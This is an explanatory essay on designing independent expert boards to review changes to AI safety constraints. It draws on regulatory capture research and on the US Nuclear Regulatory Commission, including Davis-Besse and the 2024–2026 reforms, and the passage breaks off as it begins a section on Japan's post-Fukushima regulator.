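# Independent expert review boards with authority over changes to AI safety constraints

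## What an expert review board would decide, and how one can be designed

An independent expert review board for AI safety is a group of specialists, outside a company's management, who must approve or at least give an opinion on changes to the safety limits on the company's AI systems. AI developers write most of these limits. They choose which requests a model refuses, which protections it needs before customers can use it and which test results would delay a launch, and they can revise these choices later. Advocates of review boards want people with no stake in the product to examine the revisions before they take effect. Nuclear regulators, drug agencies and hospitals have worked with panels of outside experts for decades, with mixed results.

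Many of the limits are in frontier safety policies, which describe how a company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do about them. The evaluation group METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a policy. All twelve policies provided for their own revision, though companies differ in whose consent a revision needs. Such provisions make sense because nobody in 2023 knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do, but they also let a developer loosen a limit just when it starts to cost money.

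### Constraints and constraint changes

A safety constraint is a limit placed on an AI system or its developer for safety. A constraint change is a decision to add, tighten, loosen, reinterpret or remove one. Constraints come in four kinds.

| Kind | What it fixes | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule | Which requests the model declines | Answer the request for one group of users |
| Required safeguard | Which protections must be running, such as output filters or defences against theft of the model | Replace human review of suspicious conversations with automated review |
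| Capability threshold | The level of ability at which stricter protections apply | Raise the level, or change the test that measures it |
| Release condition | What must be true before launch | Allow launch while some tests are still running |

Reinterpretation is the easiest change to overlook. At the time of METR's comparison, Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and deploy biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's equivalent threshold was "meaningful" assistance to novices. Someone has to decide whether a test result amounts to significant or meaningful help, and a developer that sets a high bar for either loosens the constraint without changing its text. A board with authority only over the text would not see that decision.

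Suppose a developer's model refuses detailed questions about how viruses spread, mutate and escape immunity, because the answers could help someone build a weapon. Virologists complain that the refusals hinder vaccine research, so the developer proposes to relax them for laboratories whose identity and credentials it has verified. The proposal changes one refusal rule, but it also adds a new safeguard, the verification scheme, and depends on a judgement about how capable the model is. Many of a reviewer's questions would be technical, such as how often verification fails, how easily an outsider could use a laboratory's account, and how much the model adds to the published literature. The reviewer would also have to make a value judgement about how much extra chance of a catastrophe, however small, faster medical research is worth, when most of the people who would bear the risk will never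 hear of the decision.

### The case for delegation, and its limits

An expert review board is a middle option between two simpler arrangements. The first makes constraints unchangeable, as Germany's constitution does with a few basic principles. This keeps anyone from eroding the constraints, but it also prevents corrections, and some constraints will turn out to be wrong because AI abilities change within months. The second lets any elected majority rewrite constraints at will, like ordinary legislation. The majority could then fix errors quickly, but it could also remove protections after a single election or effective lobbying campaign. With an expert board, a constraint can change only after people who understand it have heard the reasons.

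Political scientists call such bodies non-majoritarian institutions. These institutions exercise public authority, but voters do not elect their members and elected politicians do not manage them day to day. Central banks and competition authorities are the usual examples. Much of the argument for them comes from Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who wrote on European regulation from the 1990s onward, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) discusses when a democracy may legitimately hand over such authority.

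The most familiar reason for using experts is their knowledge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret, so publishing more would not by itself let outsiders check a developer's claims. The paper proposes auditors with deep access to private information, whose job would be close to that of a board's staff.

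Majone put more weight on credible commitment. The idea comes from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that a policy that is best when announced may no longer be best for the policymaker when the time comes to carry it out. People foresee this and discount the announcement. An AI developer faces the same problem. Before training a model, it can easily promise not to release one that helps novices with pathogens. Once it has spent the money and a rival has launched, the promise is harder to keep, and a company that can amend its own policy can escape it. Ministers face a similar temptation as an election approaches. Giving the decision to someone who does not share the temptation makes the promise believable.

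Majone concluded that a delegate who supplies only expertise can obey whoever delegated the task, but one who supplies credibility must be able to refuse. An advisory panel can therefore improve a developer's knowledge, but it does little to make the developer's promises more believable.

One objection to all this is that experts have no mandate to settle questions of value. A virologist knows more than a voter about viral evolution but has no better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. Experts also disagree about what the rules are for. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts in 17 interviews which goals regulation should serve and got 14 different answers (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024). Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Majone and Tucker both accept much of the objection. Majone would leave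 decisions that mainly redistribute gains and losses to elected majorities. Tucker would delegate only where the legislature can state the goal clearly, public preferences about it are fairly settled, and the agency will not have to make large choices about values.

The usual reply is to have elected bodies set the goal and experts pursue it, while the elected bodies keep an override that is slow and public enough to discourage casual use. The Bank of England works this way. The government sets the inflation target, and a committee of the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. The Treasury can direct the Bank only in extreme economic circumstances, by an order that lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it.

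The reply holds only partly for AI, because catastrophic risk, unlike inflation, has no agreed numerical measure. Neither of the two sets of public rules that METR compared with company policies provides one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define their own risk tiers, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. If a legislature told a board to prevent "unreasonable" risk, it would leave the board to make a value judgment presented as a technical one. Separating value questions from technical ones works only if legislators are willing to be specific, and they often have reasons not to be.

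### Regulatory capture

A board with a clear mandate can still fail through regulatory capture, in which the industry it oversees steers its decisions away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The modern theory starts with *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He proposed that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit, whereas economists had tended to assume that governments regulate to protect the public. The state can coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hinder substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would seek to keep competitors out, and he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. The public tends to lose because each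 voter has little at stake in any one rule and little reason to study it, while the firms have a great deal at stake.

Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where railroad hauls were long, and attributed this to the influence of railroads, which feared trucks mostly on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* relays another explanation, that states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads. The figures therefore fit regulation in the public interest as well as they fit capture.

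This weakness runs through much of the later literature, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- state a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

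Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or that it gained from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. In their view, even the Civil Aeronautics Board, perhaps the best American candidate, is not a proven case, because proof of the industry's intent and action remains elusive. They apply the same standard to a letter that capture theorists often cite. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Olney was predicting what the commission would become, so his letter is not evidence that the prediction came true.

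The first requirement is the hardest to meet, because people disagree about the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that elected bodies have passed. If a legislature gave a review board a specific goal, outsiders could use that goal to detect capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suppose that a regulation brings benefits B and costs K, and that capture takes away C. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K exceeds some cutoff η. Capture is strong when it pushes B − K − C below η, so that the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation, and weak when enough benefit remains. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a cutoff of zero, the rule is still worth keeping if capture takes away less than 6. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is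 common and strong capture rare, so a board that industry sometimes sways may still be better than no board. However, Olney's letter suggests that C should include another harm, since a board that reassures the public without checking anything can delay better oversight.

In Stigler's account, industries wanted more regulation to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think it is now more common for firms to get rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. This is the obvious danger for a board that rules on loosening AI safety constraints. Carpenter and Moss also observe that corrosive capture within an agency often comes with greater independence from the legislature, which complicates the case for delegation. An agency insulated from politicians can be left with the regulated firms as its only regular contacts.

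Firms can influence regulators without offering them money or a job. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how American bank regulators repeatedly loosened rules before the crash of 2007–2008, apparently persuaded that this served the public. Kwak identified three channels of influence, according to an article in ProMarket. Regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social circle. This influence is hard to prove. Kwak acknowledges that many of the banking decisions were open to reasonable disagreement at the time, and Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have too many causes to isolate this one. Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture to the same test as other claims of capture,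 which includes showing intent by the firms.

Regulators can also favour industry because they depend on it for information. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on fields so complex that regulators must get their facts from the firms. Even a regulator that wants only to serve the public can then make decisions that favour industry, though these may still be better than a ban or no rules at all. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described an aggressive version, called information capture, in which firms overwhelm an agency with more technical material than it can assess.

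Deference, which an outsider can usually observe, means accepting the overseen party's judgement or evidence without independent testing, whether or not any capture is present. A board that approves the virology proposal on the strength of the developer's own tests has deferred, but often nobody can tell whether it was captured. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases of capture, which is reasonable when the aim is to prove an accusation. People designing a board can guard against a shared outlook and reliance on the developer's information without first showing that either has corrupted anyone.

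### Capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on technology regulation, lists conditions that make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, firms that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. It treats AI as a prime example. Evidence that capture has happened is harder to find.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) provide the largest catalogue of capture mechanisms in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27, from lobbying to the funding of academic research, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape debate and knowledge were among the most frequent, along with violations and contentious readings of existing law. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They describe capture as an emergency but state that the study does not measure how far it has gone, and a count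 from news stories partly reflects what reporters choose to cover. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the study provides considerable evidence of what industry does but much less on whether policy moved as a result.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They feared weak rules, or none, more than the rules against newcomers that Stigler described. They named agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence through academia. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before either California's law or the European code existed, so the interviewees' view on capture may be out of date, though the list of channels is probably less so.

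Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, directly tested whether companies capture regulators through the information they supply. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, so public comments alone do not look like a means of information capture. That finding is reassuring about public comments, but a review board would depend on the developer's unpublished test results, which have no other source.

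There are two more reasons to use the word "capture" carefully. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022), a study of 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether it was captured, even when given a common definition, and that the groups that had lost were more likely to say it was. Groups other than AI companies could also gain from capturing a board. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, health care and the media. Under such pressure, a board might keep a constraint too tight.

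### Five design choices

Boards differ in who appoints the members, how secure the members' seats are, whether the boards' decisions are binding, what expertise and staff they have, and who funds them.

The first design question is who appoints the members, because that choice can determine the board's decisions before it hears any case. A developer that picks its own reviewers can choose people who already share its views, even if all of them are honest. A government can do the same for political ends. Appointing professors only partly solves this. Birhane and colleagues describe how AI companies fund academic work, pay researchers who keep their university posts, and control the computing power that research needs. The field is so small that an appointing body may find no experts without industry ties. In that situation, many bodies issue a conflict waiver, which officially allows a member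 to take part in a matter despite having a financial interest in it. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for anyone moving between industry and audit work in either direction.

A seat is secure if nobody can take it away over an unwelcome decision. Tenure protection means a member can be removed before the term ends only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. American courts have been re-examining the legal force of such rules since 2025. The length of the term also matters, and so does whether it can be renewed, because a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it. Moss and Carpenter report the view that judges are harder to capture than regulators partly because judges serve for life. Secure seats also protect bad members, which is one more reason for the public override.

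A board with advisory authority gives opinions that the decision-maker may reject, while a board with binding authority makes decisions that the overseen body must follow. Veto-only power falls between the two, since the board can block a proposal but cannot force one through. A veto over loosening alone would have one advantage for AI constraints, because a developer that found a dangerous flaw could tighten a rule the same day without asking anyone. But it would not help with a constraint that was too weak from the start. A board's influence also depends heavily on what happens when it doesn't respond. If a proposal takes effect unless members object within two weeks, a busy board approves most proposals by default.

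Board members who meet a few times a year and have no staff will mostly read what the developer's staff wrote, which leads them to defer to the developer. The research that Moss and Carpenter collected supports in-house expertise as a remedy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that American public health agencies with their own scientific competence stayed more independent of industry than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. McCarty recommends career paths that do not run through the regulated firms, and Kwak suggests giving someone inside the agency the standing job of arguing the contrary case. For AI, the staff would also need access to model internals, training processes, records of internal decisions and interviews with employees, all of which Brundage and colleagues list. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the company's.

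The way a board is funded can undo the other four. Before the financial crisis, by Kwak's account, the US Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from the banks it supervised, and it seems to have tried to attract them by promising lax oversight. The problem was that banks could choose their regulator. A compulsory levy would remove much of that temptation if the developer could not negotiate the rate or turn to a rival board. Government funding avoids dependence on industry money but lets legislators put pressure on the board by cutting its budget. Brundage and colleagues think it is urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. They also want standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

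## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its reactor safeguards committee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. No company may build or run a commercial reactor without its licence, and it can order a working plant to shut down. The NRC is probably the clearest American example of binding authority over safety decisions. A separate panel of engineers and scientists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews some of the same questions but can only give advice.

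Congress created the commission in 1974 to end a conflict of interest. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics argued that promotion weakened regulation. The Energy Reorganization Act abolished the old agency, gave licensing to the new commission and moved research and promotion to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

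### A regulator with binding authority

The founding statute, the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers*, gives the commission five members. The president nominates them, the Senate must consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Members serve five-year terms and may hold no other job. The first five received terms of one to five years, so one term has ended every summer since. This staggering gives the commission limited protection, because a president who serves a full four-year term normally fills four of the five seats. Only the party limit reserves two seats for people outside the president's party.

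Each commissioner has one vote, and three commissioners make a quorum. The chairman also runs the staff and holds that post only as long as the president wishes. The statute lets the president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of these causes.

The commission had about 3,000 employees, according to the American Nuclear Society's article *The NRC*, which predates the recent cuts. They include specialists who can repeat an applicant's calculations and inspectors who work full time at the plants. Few review boards have had comparable resources to check applicants' claims rather than defer to them.

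Reactor owners and other licensees pay for most of this. The commission bills them by the hour for reviews and inspections and charges annual fees, while taxpayers cover certain activities that Congress has excluded from the fees. Owners cannot switch to another regulator, so these fees lack the flaw Kwak described at the Office of Thrift Supervision. Congress still sets the budget. The White House reviews it beforehand and has more recently begun to review the commission's rules too, as Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out.

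### How a plant changes a safety condition

A reactor's licence is based on its final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it would. The licence also includes technical specifications, which set binding conditions such as temperature and pressure limits and the equipment that must be working. Owners change their plants too often for the commission to approve every small change, such as a new valve.

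The regulation that sorts small changes from large ones is 10 CFR 50.59, and eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* gives its text as of July 2026. An owner may go ahead without approval if the change leaves the technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. The owner needs a licence amendment first if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report already covers;
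- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make possible a different type of accident from any in the report;
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
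- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive fission products;
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the plant's safety.

Suppose an owner wants to replace a cooling pump with a different model. If the new pump delivers the flow that the safety report assumes and fails no more often, the owner's engineers can record their reasoning and install it. If it starts more slowly, and the delay would let more fuel overheat in an accident, the owner may have to apply to the commission for approval first.

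The commission places a lot of trust in the owner by letting it make this judgement. The owner must write down why the change needed no amendment, keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the commission a summary of all such changes at least every 24 months. Inspectors can then challenge the reasoning, but usually after the work is done.

The last criterion restricts changes to the method of calculation, because an owner who cannot meet a safety limit under one method might switch to another that gives more favorable results. Under 50.59 the owner may alter a method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative, and may switch to another method only if the commission has approved it for that use. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from replacing the test behind a capability threshold without review, even if the wording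 of the threshold stayed the same.

The regulation is weaker against a series of small changes. Each new change is compared with the safety report as revised after earlier changes, so an owner could in principle make several minimal increases in risk, each measured from a slightly worse starting point. The technical specifications and barrier limits restrict how far this can go, but AI safety constraints often have no equivalent limits.

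Changes that fail the test need a licence amendment under sections 50.90 to 50.92. The owner applies, the commission notifies the public, and the staff judge the request by the considerations that govern a new licence. The owner must also submit an analysis of whether the amendment involves a "significant hazards consideration". By the three tests in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*, it does not if it would avoid:

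- a significant increase in the probability or consequences of an accident already analysed;
- the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- a significant reduction in a margin of safety.

If an amendment passes all three tests, the commission can put it into effect immediately, even while a request for a hearing is pending. The tests only determine whether a hearing must come first. The NRC has explained that every amendment still requires a finding of reasonable assurance that it will not endanger public health and safety.

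A different regulation, 10 CFR 50.109, applies when the commission wants to tighten the rules for an existing plant, which it calls backfitting. According to eCFR's *Backfitting*, the commission must normally show that a new requirement would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost to the plant. Its analysis can cover the risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, installation costs, downtime and the burden on the commission's own staff. A new staff interpretation of an existing rule also counts as a backfit, so the commission cannot use one to avoid the analysis.

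The commission can skip the cost test when it enforces an existing rule or commitment, requires whatever is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or redefines what level of protection is adequate. If adequate protection is at stake, it must act regardless of cost, and in an emergency it can write the justification afterwards. It relied on the adequate protection exception in 2012 when it ordered American plants to prepare for a prolonged power loss like the one at Fukushima.

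These regulations let an owner make small relaxations without approval but require the regulator to justify most improvements it orders. This is nearly the reverse of a board that can veto only loosening. Owners get this protection because they may have spent billions of dollars on a plant that met the rules at the time, and rebuilding it is expensive. An AI developer can often add a filter or a refusal rule far more cheaply, so the argument for protecting developers from new requirements is weaker, at least for constraints that do not require retraining a model.

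### The safeguards committee

The safeguards committee owes much of its present form to a dispute over secrecy. In 1956 an earlier version of the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that it lacked enough information to be confident that Fermi 1, a fast reactor proposed near Detroit, could run safely at its site. The agency granted a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the committee's letter confidential, as J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on reactor applications. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, though the cause was a loose piece of metal that blocked the coolant.

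The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* allows the committee up to fifteen members, whom the commission appoints for four-year terms. They review safety studies and licence applications referred to them and advise on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2039*, the members choose their own chairman and receive a daily rate. They normally serve no more than three terms. NRC's *ACRS Membership* lists expertise ranging from metallurgy and chemistry to digital control systems and severe accidents, and the committee can hire consultants where it lacks expertise.

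In a typical reactor review, the applicant submits its safety analysis and the commission's staff spend months or years questioning it. Committee members read the staff's evaluation, question the applicant and the staff at meetings that are mostly open to the public, and send the commission a letter with their conclusions. The staff usually reply in writing. The commissioners can reject the committee's advice, but the letter is public, so opponents, journalists and members of Congress can use it.

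This gives the committee more influence than its formal powers suggest. It also explains why a commission with thousands of employees might want fifteen more experts. The staff negotiate with applicants for years and have deadlines to meet, while committee members did not write the evaluation and have not committed to a completion date. But the committee is not fully independent, because the commission appoints its members, decides whether to reappoint them and employs the staff who support them. This arrangement protects the committee better from the industry than from commissioners who want less advice.

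### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

The commission's binding authority failed in a serious case at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. The control rods enter the reactor vessel through metal nozzles in its steel lid. In early 2001 workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of that plant's nozzles. A crack that went far enough around could let the pressure inside eject the nozzle and drain cooling water from the reactor. In August the commission asked owners of similar plants for information about their nozzles and wanted the most susceptible plants inspected by 31 December.

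FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. In November 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December, but never issued it. After talks with the company, they accepted a shutdown on 16 February, along with temporary precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the reactor's lid beside it. Cooling water had leaked through the crack, and boric acid in the water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. All that remained was a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure alone. The commission later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of damage to the reactor core over the preceding year.

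The commission's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, reported on the decision in December 2002 and concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown was largely behind the delay. The Inspector General also found that the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although the legal standard is reasonable assurance of safety. This shifted the burden of proof from the owner to the regulator. Richard Meserve, then chairman of the commission, rejected the finding that cost had displaced safety and defended the staff's judgement.

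The Government Accountability Office, which investigates agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the staff had lacked clear guidance on when to order a shutdown and that their risk estimate was flawed and poorly documented. It also criticised the commission for missing signs of corrosion in earlier years, and I would give that criticism serious weight alongside the argument over dates.

 The acid had been eating the steel for years, while the disputed delay lasted less than seven weeks.

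In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that its employees had given the commission false information about past inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The commission had already fined the company $5.45 million, and the plant had stayed closed for two years.

The case only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The company plainly acted with intent, and the decision moved towards its interest, but part of its influence came through deception that the staff did not detect. Deference is much easier to establish, because the staff relied on the company's account of its own inspections when they could have insisted on a new one. The safeguards committee offered little protection because the law does not require the commission to refer shutdown orders to it.

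### The case that the commission is too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think the commission usually errs by being too cautious. A regulator gets blamed for an accident but rarely for a reactor that nobody built, so it has reason to keep asking questions. Hourly fees may make this worse, because the applicant pays for the time spent on every question.

The most cited recent example is NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors. The commission accepted its first design for review in March 2017, finished the technical review in August 2020 and completed the certification in January 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application. Much of that was engineering that any careful designer would have needed to do anyway, so the $500 million overstates the cost of regulation. Still, few start-ups could afford to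 spend that much before selling anything.

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those the commission has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames a policy of guarding against remote risks without considering the downsides of that caution, including pollution from other energy sources.

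The comparison of reactor numbers is weaker evidence than the order suggests. In the 1970s electricity demand grew more slowly, construction costs rose, and utilities cancelled many reactors they had already ordered. Between 2012 and 2018 the commission licensed fourteen large reactors, and their owners completed only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Regulation can also raise construction costs, but a lack of licences did not stop the other twelve.

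The complaint about ignored benefits is harder to dismiss. If a safety rule keeps a coal plant running in place of a reactor, people may die from the pollution, and a regulator responsible only for reactor safety has no reason to count those deaths. A board overseeing AI constraints would face the same problem with the vaccine researchers in the earlier example.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress acted first, with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act directed the commission to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society, and to change its mission statement accordingly. It also set deadlines for some applications and reduced hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors. Large majorities of both parties supported it.

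The executive order of May 2025 went considerably further. It called for:

- a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running;
- caps on hourly fees to enforce those deadlines;
- a reorganisation of the commission with staff cuts, though the teams for new reactors could grow;
- a review and "wholesale revision" of its regulations, with final rules within 18 months;
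- a reduction of the safeguards committee to the minimum that the law requires.

The fee caps reverse the old incentive. The commission had no financial reason to hurry when it billed by the hour, but under a cap it loses income when a difficult review runs long. The order also required the commission to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing decisions. This brings back some of the mix of goals that the Atomic Energy Commission had before Congress separated them in 1974.

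The commission started with modest changes. It rescinded a limited number of regulations in November 2025 (NRC, 2025), and in April 2026 it published *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026), which took effect in May. It proposed larger changes that summer, including a 553-page revision of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes this revision as perhaps the most consequential in a generation.

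The first major change to the reactor regulations under the order became final only on 22 October 2026, a month before the order's deadline. It lets applicants use test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy Department or the Department of War. The order had called for the commission to consider only new risks in such designs. According to the release in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the final version is more cautious, because applicants must still show that they meet the commission's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A week later the commission finalised faster procedures for contested hearings, with a target of about a year for most cases.

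A July 2026 proposal on radiation has drawn more opposition. The commission proposed to stop requiring plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits, and to use fixed dose thresholds instead, with some workers' doses averaged over several years. The long-standing requirement is based on the assumption that any extra radiation carries some extra risk of cancer. The executive order says this assumption lacks a sound scientific basis, although a National Academies committee endorsed it in 2006 as the best fit to the evidence.

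Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the commission, questioned the whole programme in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 18 September. They counted 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents, and noted that the commission had already completed a reorganisation. They asked how it would judge whether the new rules protect the public as well as the old ones, and what results would make it restore a rule it had removed. They also requested the staff's formal dissents and the safeguards committee's letters. The dissents exist because the commission has procedures for employees to object in writing. An AI review board would find these procedures easy to copy.

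The safeguards committee began working within the order's narrower limits well before the commission changed its regulations. NRC's *730th Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2025), a notice for a meeting that November, cites the instruction to concentrate on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues. On 17 November 2026 the commission published a direct final rule to make the change permanent. This type of rule skips the usual proposal stage but fails if the agency receives significant adverse comments. Comments are due by 17 December. Without such comments, the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027.

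Gayed (2026) lists the changes in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors that approves of them. The committee will no longer automatically review applications to renew reactor licences, and the commission expects 85 of these. It will need the commission's approval to start general safety studies, and it will stop regularly reviewing the agency's research. It will also no longer review physical security or emergency planning outside the plant.

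Gayed calls the committee a bottleneck, but the savings he reports are small. Each renewal would need 87.5 fewer hours of review and $23,000 less in travel, or about 7,400 hours and $2 million across all 85. He argues that the committee's reviews also added months of delay, which may matter more to owners than the direct cost. Cutting the committee's review of routine renewals is sensible if the staff's own review is sound. Losing the power to start studies seems more serious, because a committee that can examine only what the commission refers to it may never see a problem the commission has overlooked.

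The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, saying in the commission's announcement that the rule reflected the committee's mission (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards will continue because the statute requires them. The statute also requires the committee to exist, but it sets a maximum of fifteen members and no minimum, so the committee could be made smaller without amending the statute.

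Reactor developers stand to gain from these reforms, but an elected Congress changed the commission's goals openly and an elected president then pushed further, so calling the reforms regulatory capture would be too simple. Carpenter proposes measuring the public interest by statute, which would make the ADVANCE Act part of the standard. Whether the executive order stays within that standard is harder to judge and will depend largely on the final radiation and licensing rules. It is too early for accident or inspection data to settle the question.

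### Proposals to license AI in a similar way

Several people have proposed licensing frontier AI, usually by analogy with safety-critical industries in general rather than the commission alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain capability level and be able to withdraw the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license developers of advanced models. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues treated licensing as one option but warned that it could reduce competition and lead to regulatory capture.

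*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal closest to nuclear practice. It draws on nuclear safety, among other fields, and would require a developer to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The developer would carry the burden of proof, as a reactor owner is supposed to. Under such a system, the NRC staff could have refused the delay at Davis-Besse without proof of a crack.

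Critics doubt that the model would transfer. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate a powerful technology in a few companies and shut out the open research that helps people defend against misuse. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues questioned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* whether a government agency could obtain the expertise and workable standards that licensing requires, and warned that licensing could entrench the largest firms.

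The nuclear regulations give some support to the second objection. The test in 50.59 works because engineers can measure a change against each plant's agreed safety analysis, which lists accidents and uses approved methods of calculation. Frontier AI has no equally settled baseline, so a phrase such as "more than a minimal increase" in risk would leave most of the decision to whoever interprets it. A regulator could still require developers to write a safety analysis and keep it current, but reviewers would have to judge the early versions with much less experience of accidents than nuclear engineers have.

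## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

In 1974, the United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Japan did not do so until 2012, the year after a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. An inquiry appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded that the industry had captured its regulator, which the Diet had already voted to replace.

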